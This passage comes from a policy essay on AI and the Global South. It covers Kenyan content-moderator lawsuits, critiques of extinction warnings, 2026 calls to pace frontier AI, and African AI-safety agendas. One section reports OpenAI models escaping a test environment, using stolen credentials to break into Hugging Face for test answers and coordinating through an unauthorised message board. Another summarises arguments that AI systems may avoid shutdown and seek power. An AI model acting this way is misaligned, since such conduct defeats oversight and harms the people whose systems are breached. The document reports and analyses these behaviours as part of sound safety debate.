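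Meanwhile the moderation centre had closed, eliminating more than 200 jobs. Sama presented the closure as its own decision, while Nothias attributes it to Meta. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. According to a report cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the migrants among them would have to leave Kenya without their jobs and would therefore lose access to its courts.

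That June, Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had worked in Facebook's own software. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) described the ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove, a British non-profit, supports the moderators and had reason to stress the ruling's importance. Ongaya also ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychological care, but these interim orders applied only until the court decided the case.

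Mediation failed that October. According to DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (2023), the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December a judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied the court over the moderators' unpaid wages.

In the most recent development, on 22 April 2026, the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination over an affidavit in which, the moderators say, she wrongly denied that Meta had any part in hiring or dismissing them. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that several people who had given evidence for Sama must also appear, and that the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The two combined cases had 187 petitioners by then. The court had not yet decided whether either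 company broke the law.

Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a suit by other former moderators. The claim works out at 120 million shillings a person, or about 167 years' pay at 60,000 shillings a month, so they are asking for much more than lost wages.

Mutemi also leads a case against Meta over hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. Kenya's High Court allowed the case to proceed in April 2025. The claimants want Facebook to employ enough moderators who know the region's languages and cultures. This fits with the demand for better conditions, since each moderator on a larger team can view less of the worst material.

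### When the client leaves

AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama kept labelling AI data for Meta after it gave up moderation. In April 2026 Meta ended the labelling contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. No other client was ready to take on the staff. *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) describes an industry in which a few American companies provide much of the work. The IFC, the World Bank's lending arm for private companies, had inspected Sama's fire exits, but Vota complains that nobody assessed what would happen if the client left.

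Contract work is insecure in rich countries too. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after losing its own moderation contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a Spanish union is asking a court to cancel the layoffs, and that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. But Spain's main unions had negotiated a redundancy package, while workers in Nairobi had six days' notice, according to Shopifreaks.

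Not all of the 1,108 jobs were lost to AI. Meta had paused its work with Sama in March, after allegations that workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* also describes two longer trends in Meta's moderation, a shift to automated filtering and the transfer of some contracts to cheaper suppliers. Only the filtering replaces people with machines. The transfers move the work to other people, perhaps in another poor country, and make it risky for any one government to insist on higher pay.

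Data workers can also help to automate their own work. The Kenyan labellers produced examples that trained a detector to do their sorting, and developers now use capable models to label data for other models. The work that remains for people tends to favour those with specialist training, who can judge a piece of code or a medical answer. Even that work is not secure. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 Scale AI, an American company in which Meta has invested, cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for leading AI laboratories. The company said it was still investing in that business.

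Kenya's government continues to promote outsourcing as a source of jobs for young people. Shortly before Sama cut more than 1,000 jobs, the government announced that the firm ADEC Innovations had pledged $10 million and 2,000 jobs. Outsourcing firms also run call centres and answer customers' messages, and chatbots can now handle many of the routine enquiries. The first effect will probably be fewer new hires, because clients can let contracts shrink as workers leave. Countries hoping to enter the industry would then miss out on jobs, and redundancy figures would not include that loss.

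### Who should be liable

President William Ruto took the outsourcing firms' side. In December 2024 he told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that he was preparing to sign a law to protect them, so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", TIME reported. But Clause 10 of the bill would make the local firms solely liable for claims, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. That would protect foreign clients such as Meta instead. Kenya has since signed a call for control of frontier AI, so its government can favour strict rules for the most powerful models and light ones for the companies that hire its citizens.

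Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, and Naftali Wambalo, a representative of the content moderators, denounced the bill alongside Mutemi in August 2025 (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Tech workers then challenged it in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally after lobbying by technology companies and their local agents (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*).

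The government can argue that lawsuits drive employers away and cite Sama, which was going into liquidation in November 2026 (TIME, 2026). But Sama had lost its largest client seven months earlier, and its legal costs would have been easier to bear with a thousand more people doing paid work. Better working conditions might also have prevented the lawsuits.

The liquidation also shows a problem with Clause 10. If only the local contractor is liable, it may close before a court rules on injured workers' claims, and the company that benefited from their work owes them nothing. Making the client liable would give Meta or OpenAI a reason to inspect quotas and counselling before signing. This would matter most where the contractor is small.

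The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation that monitors technology companies, made a similar complaint that month about workers having to pursue a contractor. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), it demanded compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Kenya could meet the last demand by requiring safety conditions in every outsourcing contract. Clients could still move to a country with weaker rules, so the requirement would work better if Ghana and the Philippines adopted it too.

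## The argument that extinction warnings serve rich states and AI companies

Some critics think extinction warnings are useful to the AI companies that issue them. They argue that a company that presents itself as humanity's guardian draws attention away from people it is already harming, many of them in poor countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Kenyan labellers who read violent and abusive text for the company reported taking home at most $2 an hour. Critics say rich governments gain as well, because they and the companies they host become the obvious managers of the danger.

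### Existential risk for particular peoples

Singh and Vale challenged the usual idea of existential risk in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. The paper predates ChatGPT and, judging by its references, was probably written in 2021. They were doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden, and they wrote it for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. They complain that scholars of existential risk imagine a single catastrophe that wipes everyone out, caused by something like an asteroid or a superintelligent machine.

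They prefer to separate the hazard, which is the harmful event, from people's exposure and vulnerability to it. When chatbots take over call-centre work, for example, the hazard is the same in Manila and Munich. But more people in the Philippines depend on such jobs (exposure), and they have less unemployment support (vulnerability). Several hazards, none of which could end humanity, may together ruin a population that is badly placed to withstand them. Singh and Vale call such results "existentially adverse outcomes".

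Singh and Vale describe three kinds of hazard. The military hazard is autonomous weapons, which they say the North develops and mostly uses against people in the South. The economic hazard is the automation of outsourced work. They cite a news report that call centres used bots less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% of the time by early 2021. The environmental hazard is mining and electronic waste, which do more damage where regulators are weak and short of money. They conclude that these dangers are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones that existential risk scholars predict.

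Their claim about magnitude needs an estimate of how many people would die or lose their livelihoods, and they give none. Their military evidence is also mixed. The 2012 casualty report they cite covers American drone strikes, in which people chose the targets. The drones in their Libyan example were Turkish, and UNCTAD classes Türkiye as a developing country, so even that case is not simply one of Northern weapons and Southern victims.

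Singh and Vale's most interesting argument turns Bostrom's own vocabulary around. Bostrom counts "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, as an existential catastrophe. Singh and Vale propose that the term should also cover a world that escapes hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South in the process. Whether it does depends on whether the harm is irremediable. Poverty that a later generation could end would not meet Bostrom's definition, but a permanent order in which a rich minority controls the machines and no one else has any means of changing it probably would.

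### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise, ask why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI usually means a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the goal of building AGI is largely rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

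They explained the link in a public conversation, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some also wanted to create a superior successor to humanity, an idea that became transhumanism. By the 1990s, transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI could achieve in one generation what selective breeding could not. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism and six related movements: extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to find where their money does the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

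Torres divides these movements into "doomers", who think AGI may well kill everyone, and accelerationists, who think it probably will not. Torres says both camps want the same future, in which people become digital, colonise space and stop dying. If that is right, extinction warnings and promises of paradise come from the same source and both direct money towards building that future.

Gebru recalls first hearing the argument for AI safety more than ten years earlier. Someone told her that even a tiny chance that a superintelligent machine would cause human extinction outweighed every other concern, because so many people might live in the future. She thought the argument was ridiculous, but its supporters were then on the fringe of her field. They later became some of the field's main funders, and she cites the hundreds of millions of dollars that effective altruists put into Anthropic.

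Gebru and Torres argue at the end of their paper that treating AGI as a safety problem serves AI companies. In the summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a company that does this can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it makes unsafe products, concentrates power and escapes blame for the results. Gebru and Torres add that the environmental costs and harmful outputs fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Many of these people live in rich countries, so the argument is not yet about North and South. Kwet's account of Southern minerals, data and cheap labour provides that connection.

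Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls TESCREAL a loosely connected group of beliefs and doubts that the label explains anything. The list of wealthy backers in Jaiswal's summary partly supports this doubt. It includes both Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on existential risk, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who scorns such fears, so the label cannot explain why one warns of extinction and the other does not.

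### Who set the agenda in 2023

Complaints about the first AI safety summit, held in Britain, concerned the guest list and agenda more than philosophy. Ashby, a foreign policy specialist in Washington, wrote in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that the G7, the OECD and the summit were playing a disproportionate part in the discussion, and that international meetings had mainly involved countries able to develop AI. Ashby suggested taking the subject to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that Uganda had just begun to chair. India, itself part of the Global South, later made a similar complaint.

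Ashby still wanted governments to address existential risk. Ashby listed the automation of nuclear launch decisions and the use of language models to develop biological weapons among the dangers that could affect everyone, and compared them to nuclear arms, where a few states' decisions threaten the whole world. A country without a laboratory or a warhead has a strong claim to a say in such decisions, especially if the danger is real.

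### Four claims and the evidence each needs

People who say that extinction warnings serve the powerful may mean any of four things. Someone can accept one of them and reject the rest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The idea's origins and funders are Western and wealthy | Records of who developed, paid for and spread it |
| It overstates the danger | Evidence of what AI systems can do and how well people control them |
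| It ranks a hypothetical end of everyone above the present destruction of particular peoples | A moral argument, and evidence that the ranking affects money and attention |
| Its policy effects favour incumbents | A comparison of how leaders and latecomers fare under the resulting rules |

### Western origins and wealthy backers

The claim about origins is largely true. Bostrom developed the standard definition at Oxford, the 2023 statement came from a non-profit in San Francisco, and Ashby names Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the well-funded organisations that promote the subject. The amount of money is harder to establish. Gebru and Torres say that current and former billionaires have given the TESCREAL movements tens of billions of dollars, but that sum includes money for building AGI as well as for warning about it.

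None of this makes the warnings false. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy, and rejecting arguments because they come from the global North would also rule out Singh and Vale's. Scientists in rich countries produced much of the evidence for global warming, and small island states now use it against rich polluters. UN Secretary-General Guterres has also compared AI to climate change, saying that developing nations deserve an equal voice on both, according to Dunya News.

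Who makes a claim matters more when others have to take their word for it. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they rely on the developer's account, and the developer may gain from making it sound powerful. Outsiders can reasonably discount that account until someone independent has checked it.

People's circumstances affect which problems they choose to study. An Oxford philosopher or a Californian investor is fairly safe from famine, militias and unpaid wages, and extinction is one of the few disasters that money cannot protect them from. Such a person can be sincere and still give extinction more attention than a minister in Malawi would. Singh and Vale add that some risks are "sexy", a term they take from Karin Kuhlemann. These risks are easy to picture, arrive suddenly, belong to a recognised academic field and make human ingenuity look impressive, none of which is true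 of electronic waste.

One way to look for this bias is to see how people with other experiences rank the same dangers. The African Union's strategy lists ten main risks, and extinction is not among them. This suggests that people's circumstances influence their priorities, but it cannot show whose priorities are mistaken, because African officials have their own reasons to prefer problems they can solve before the next election. This part of the critics' case still supports widening the group that sets the research agenda.

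### Whether the danger is overstated

Critics who say the danger is exaggerated need evidence about AI systems, and the texts above contain little. Singh and Vale refer to "far-off AI apocalypses" without arguing that they are far off. Gebru's mockery of an argument that relies on a minute probability is fair, but it does not show that the true probability is minute.

Gebru and Torres make a more substantial point about testing. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, so companies should build narrower systems. People who fear extinction could accept this whole argument, because if nobody can test AGI properly, its developers cannot promise to control it and critics cannot be confident that it is harmless.

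The evidence has also changed since these critics wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. In September, the prime minister of Australia revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics.

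Stealing test answers is far less serious than human extinction, and these incidents do not establish how likely extinction is. But they do show that loss of control over AI agents is already a practical problem. The evidence also depends less on the companies' word than it did in 2023, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

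Company forecasts still deserve skepticism. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He has better information than nearly anyone outside the industry, but he also sells the technology he is describing. The critics have not shown that extinction warnings overstate the danger, but they are right that a company's forecast should not settle the matter.

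### The end of everyone and the destruction of some

The moral objection is that the extinction framing puts a hypothetical disaster for everyone above the actual destruction of some people. In a 2013 paper, for example, Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> as a conservative figure for the human lives that extinction would prevent. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation. By this arithmetic, a research grant with that effect is worth more than preventing a genocide of ten million people.

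The result holds only if possible future people count as much as living ones and a very small probability keeps its full weight when multiplied by a very large number. Many philosophers reject one or both of these assumptions. Anyone who does has good reason to share Gebru's reaction to the argument she heard.

But extinction can matter a great deal without those assumptions. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, most of them in the South, where more than four-fifths of humanity lives. Extinction would also destroy every people and every language. Someone who thinks, as Singh and Vale's argument suggests, that the loss of a whole people is worse than the sum of its deaths therefore has an extra reason to fear it. How highly extinction should rank then depends on whether the evidence supports the 1% figure.

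The critics' best point is that under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the destruction of an entire people can still count as "endurable". Donors who fund only work on existential risks would leave such a disaster to others, and the people who choose the definition seldom belong to the groups whose destruction it would exclude. Governments concerned with both kinds of disaster could use the broader category of catastrophic risk, if officials also considered who would be harmed.

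Whether concern about extinction takes money from work on present harms is a separate question. Ashby thinks governments can address both, and the UN Secretary-General has listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". Singh and Vale had already argued that research funding is limited and that Northern priorities determine what people study, but they offer no figures. The Bletchley Declaration's weak language on help for poorer countries is consistent with their suspicion. But rich states were reluctant to pay for development long before they worried about AI, so the Declaration does not prove that concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms.

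### The calls for pacing in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies and the American government quarreled publicly over AI policy. The two should want roughly the same policy if extinction warnings serve both AI companies and their home governments.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can follow, but they did not ask any company to slow down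 yet.

Amodei went further on 12 September, asking companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, called the fears overblown.

President Trump answered on social media two days later that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Brazil's President Lula, who spoke just before him, asked for regulation of AI and the big technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

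The next day Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards and said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were right and that they could not prevent disaster alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

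### Rich states and AI companies with different interests

Rich states no longer share one position on AI safety. Before the UN General Assembly opened, more than 20 leaders, mostly European, called for binding safety measures, but the United States did not join them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Some Southern governments also supported controls on frontier AI, so the division did not follow the Brandt line between North and South.

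The companies' warnings have caused them some trouble, which suggests that good publicity was not their only aim. Technology shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as investors considered lower demand for chips and data centres. Trump singled out Amodei in a post about his administration's criminal and regulatory powers, after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Trump thought the executives were acting against their interests, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that cost their smaller rivals more. But limits on frontier models would affect the large AI companies first, so whether regulation would serve their interests depends on the rules.

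Critics of extinction warnings also give incompatible accounts of who benefits from them. Gebru and Torres say the companies do. Trump said only China was happy about the campaign against AI. His adviser David Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts linked the September warnings to the election season and the threat from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Chinese commentators think the purpose is to contain China. Almost any large policy helps somebody, so a critic can usually infer a motive from who benefits. The disagreement is a good reason to look at what a proposed rule would do before guessing why someone proposed it.

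The United States also has little need of extinction warnings to maintain its power, since a government can keep poorer countries dependent on foreign AI by telling them that it is perfectly safe. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June the State Department official Jacob Helberg advised other countries against "digital sovereignty", the attempt to control every layer of their technology, and recommended "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. At the Security Council, Kratsios invited America's "allies and partners" to share in AI's benefits. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares the spread of AI to President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share nuclear technology, and raises the question of whether the South will own AI or merely rent it.

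The Trump administration has also controlled access to frontier models while dismissing fears about them. During the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. These restrictions cost the leading companies money, so they are poor evidence that safety rules protect incumbents. They also show that Washington can cut off Global South customers' access to a model at short notice, without any international agreement on extinction.

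### Whether pacing protects those already ahead

Critics of the companies reply that a call for everyone to slow down can serve the leading companies' interests even if AI is dangerous. Qi (2026) makes this case in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted there, says companies that are finding it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicts that "No company will actually slow down."

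Amodei's own proposals give the argument some force. He asked for slower development, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Willison quotes his warning about authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US". In the same statement, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei has a safety reason for wanting the lead to last, because a company that is well ahead has more room to be careful, but countries subject to the chip controls fall behind regardless of the reason.

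The Trump administration and the AI companies disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both want America to lead. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would help China, while Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't give China an advantage. Altman has put the priorities differently, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he too was asking Washington for help.

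Global Times has interests of its own. China's leading developers are close behind the Americans, and Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed to 2.7%. Any rule that preserved a gap would hurt Chinese developers most. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony" and called on countries to promote open-source models, which is how Chinese companies win foreign users. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports, however, that China accepts international oversight within the UN.

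Ma's prediction is testable. At the end of September, Dunya News reported in a headline that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. That is a real sacrifice, but a company can withhold a model and still use it to build the next one. Better evidence would be outside evaluators confirming that a leading company had slowed its research while its rivals were free to catch up.

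The effects of pacing also depend on its design. A ceiling on the most capable models would stop the leaders first and let others get closer, while chip controls hold back the followers and let the leaders continue. Slowing every developer by the same proportion would preserve the current ranking for longer. The claim that extinction warnings favour incumbents is therefore convincing for export controls, which some of the people issuing the warnings also want, but unproven for pacing itself. Without its own compute, Malawi would gain little from any of these measures, because American and Chinese companies would still be far ahead of it.

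## Southern researchers and governments that want catastrophic risk addressed

AI built in the leading countries can harm countries that are far behind. Some Southern researchers and governments therefore want a say in how American and Chinese companies develop their most powerful models, as well as access to the technology. African researchers and their co-authors have made this case since 2023. In autumn 2026, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a call for controls, and the prime minister of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety.

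Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed argument in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi. Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems in five to ten years.

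### Six reasons to care

Poor countries have long competed by offering cheap labour. Abungu and colleagues expect companies to automate the office work they now send abroad, such as IT services and telemarketing, and then manual work as robots improve. Employers would have less reason to produce in low-wage countries and could bring the work home. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they and China would keep most of the gains. Countries that depend on exporting labour-intensive goods and services would earn less from those exports.

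AI could also make wars more frequent and more deadly. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers a leader has to risk, and they let untrained fighters aim accurately. Automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other's mistakes with a rapid series of attacks. Later models might guide someone without expertise through making a biological weapon. Abungu and colleagues argue that a lack of chips and skills would not necessarily keep such systems from armed groups in poor countries, because weapons often come from abroad. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of arming the sides in Sudan's war. Armed groups could also get these systems through smuggling or as prices fall.

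The third danger is dictatorship that lasts. A repressive government needs many people to watch and punish its opponents, and some of those people may refuse or turn against it. AI agents could monitor everyone continuously and would be less likely to disobey out of conscience. Many Southern countries have recently had one-party or military rule, and they have weak courts and data protection laws that officials struggle to enforce. This scenario assumes that rulers can control the AI, so the same system couldn't also take over at the same time. But a country has reason to worry about both dangers while nobody knows which is more likely.

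Abungu and colleagues also fear manipulation by AI systems that have a great deal of information about their users and talk like friends. They cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. The paper's weakest claim is that low levels of education may make people easier to manipulate. This claim relies on studies of who believes misinformation, but an AI system that adapts its arguments to each listener might persuade graduates just as well.

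Their fifth concern is culture. Developers train models mostly on text that over-represents the West, then adjust them using human ratings or written principles that reflect the values of the people who supply them. One study they cite found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, which it attributed to training on human ratings. Businesses and governments everywhere may adopt such systems because they work well, and people would then live with the values built into them. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data can do much about this.

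The last reason is the risk of mass death, possibly including human extinction. Developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a reward seldom captures exactly what they intend, and human raters sometimes approve bad behaviour by mistake. The system may learn a goal that its developers did not choose. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources and power would help it achieve whatever goal it learned. A capable enough system might disempower or kill people because they were in the way. So far, Abungu and colleagues could point only to small-scale examples, such as a program that wins a game by exploiting a glitch.

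They give two reasons why this should matter to the South in particular. It would be especially unjust if people there died because of a technology that others had built and mainly profited from. Extinction would also violate a duty to care for future generations that they say is found in many Southern communities' traditions, though they cite only one example, from southern Africa.

A minister who considers extinction far-fetched could still accept the other five reasons. However, the argument's breadth makes the remedy less clear. Testing frontier models before release might catch one that pursues the wrong goal, but it would do little to stop a president from using AI to monitor the opposition, because older models are good enough for that.

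### Large risks and small gains

These reasons support a more general argument that countries that only buy a dangerous technology should be more cautious about it than countries that build it. The buyers may face much the same danger for a smaller gain, because they don't earn the builders' profits.

Suppose a new model would raise income by 1% in the country that builds it and by 0.1% in a country that buys it, but might cause a disaster costing each of them a year's income. The builder gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100, while the buyer gains only if it is below 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the builder will go ahead and the buyer will want it stopped.

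The result reverses if the country has more to gain from AI. A government that believes the World Bank's forecast of a century's development in a decade could reasonably accept a larger risk than a rich country would. Much of the disagreement with governments that put access first therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit will reach poor countries. Those governments often complain that the profits go elsewhere. If they are right, they have reason to be more careful about frontier AI as well as to ask for a larger share.

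A country cannot easily protect itself alone. If it blocks a foreign model, people can still reach it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The data centres that run the model may also be outside the country's jurisdiction. Abungu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no Southern regulator had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. Kenya's data regulator had by then acted against Worldcoin, but over consent and data handling.

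They therefore want Southern governments to influence AI while companies are still developing it. They recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, national and regional policies on its risks, and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments. Researchers and civil society groups could also apply pressure. This advice covers how to organise but not what governments should demand.

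### Four sources of influence

In an earlier ILINA paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) are more specific about what Southern countries could do. They object that research on preventing an AI catastrophe had looked almost entirely at the United States, China and Europe. They consider it plausible that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether it happens.

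Companies might train dangerous models in Southern countries, on supercomputers there or in rented data centres, and the host government's rules would then matter to everyone. This has become more plausible for a few states, such as Kazakhstan, which is planning an AI hub. But the host's power is limited because a company that dislikes the rules can often build somewhere else.

Southern countries also supply many of the people who rate models' answers, and their governments could set conditions for that work. This source of influence has weakened since 2023 because companies have automated some data work and can move the rest to another country.

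The third claim is that laws in Southern countries could help prevent a disaster, because someone there could download an open-weight model and train it further until it became dangerous. The authorities would first have to detect the training, which is hard when a person can rent the necessary computers abroad.

Finally, Southern states help to write international rules. Abungu and colleagues discuss two precedents: climate negotiations, where the argument that cutting carbon would hold back growth shaped what countries agreed to do, and disputes over drug patents, where developing countries argued that public health should come before intellectual property. Few states have enough data centres or data workers for AI companies to care about their rules, but any state can speak and vote at the United Nations.

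The climate example also shows that Southern influence can weaken controls on a shared danger. The ILINA paper asks what would happen if Southern countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Nigeria came close to that view in its speech to the UN in September 2026.

### An African agenda for AI safety

In August 2025 a group of 25 researchers, most of them at African institutions, published a plan for the continent called *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts the risks into the three categories used in that year's International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

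| Category | Meaning | Risks that the African researchers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to do harm | Surveillance, election interference, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, military abuse, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls |
| Malfunction | A system fails or makes errors | Unreliable tools, bias |
| Systemic | Widespread use harms society even if systems work | Job losses, carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste |

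Many of their examples had already happened. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which alarmed activists because the government has a poor human rights record. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments during Ghana's presidential election.

Segun and colleagues argue that local conditions can make the same technology more damaging in Africa. In rural areas that officials seldom reach, false stories may go unchallenged. Such stories led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in Congo. Sub-Saharan Africa and India will supply about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years, just as AI threatens entry-level jobs. American and Chinese companies own much of the infrastructure. African researchers also lack the computing power to run complex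 tests on frontier models.

The agenda covers catastrophic risk unevenly. Its definition of AI safety includes existential risks, but the text under a heading about "loss of control" covers armed groups hijacking military equipment, drones killing civilians and terrorists using AI for propaganda, not a model escaping human control. The agenda is therefore good evidence that African researchers want a broader kind of AI safety, but weaker evidence that they share the fear of a machine takeover.

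African governments had done little about AI safety when researchers last surveyed them. The Global Index on Responsible AI found any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. That survey ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so it does not cover the African Union's strategy or anything since. Kenya was the only country with all three kinds of activity the survey reported, which were government policies, government action and work by non-state groups, but part of the evidence was a passage in a digital masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy. Kenya is also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it has no institute of its own.

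Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

- Governments would base AI safety on human rights, with legal safeguards and a voice for the people whom AI systems affect.
- An African AI Safety Institute would test local models, study risks on the continent and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, universities and public campaigns would teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content.
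- An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, using tests in more than 25 African languages.
- The African Union would hold an annual forum on AI safety and security for at least ten years, publish a yearly report and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

The institute would do the most to address catastrophic risk, provided foreign developers let its staff examine their models, and the forum could bargain for that access. The early warning system is riskier because a government could use it to find critics as easily as deepfakes. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time and help the authorities act quickly, in countries where, as Segun and colleagues point out, many leaders do not tolerate opposition. The emphasis on human rights is meant to prevent this misuse, but the researchers do not explain who would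 stop a government that ignored human rights.

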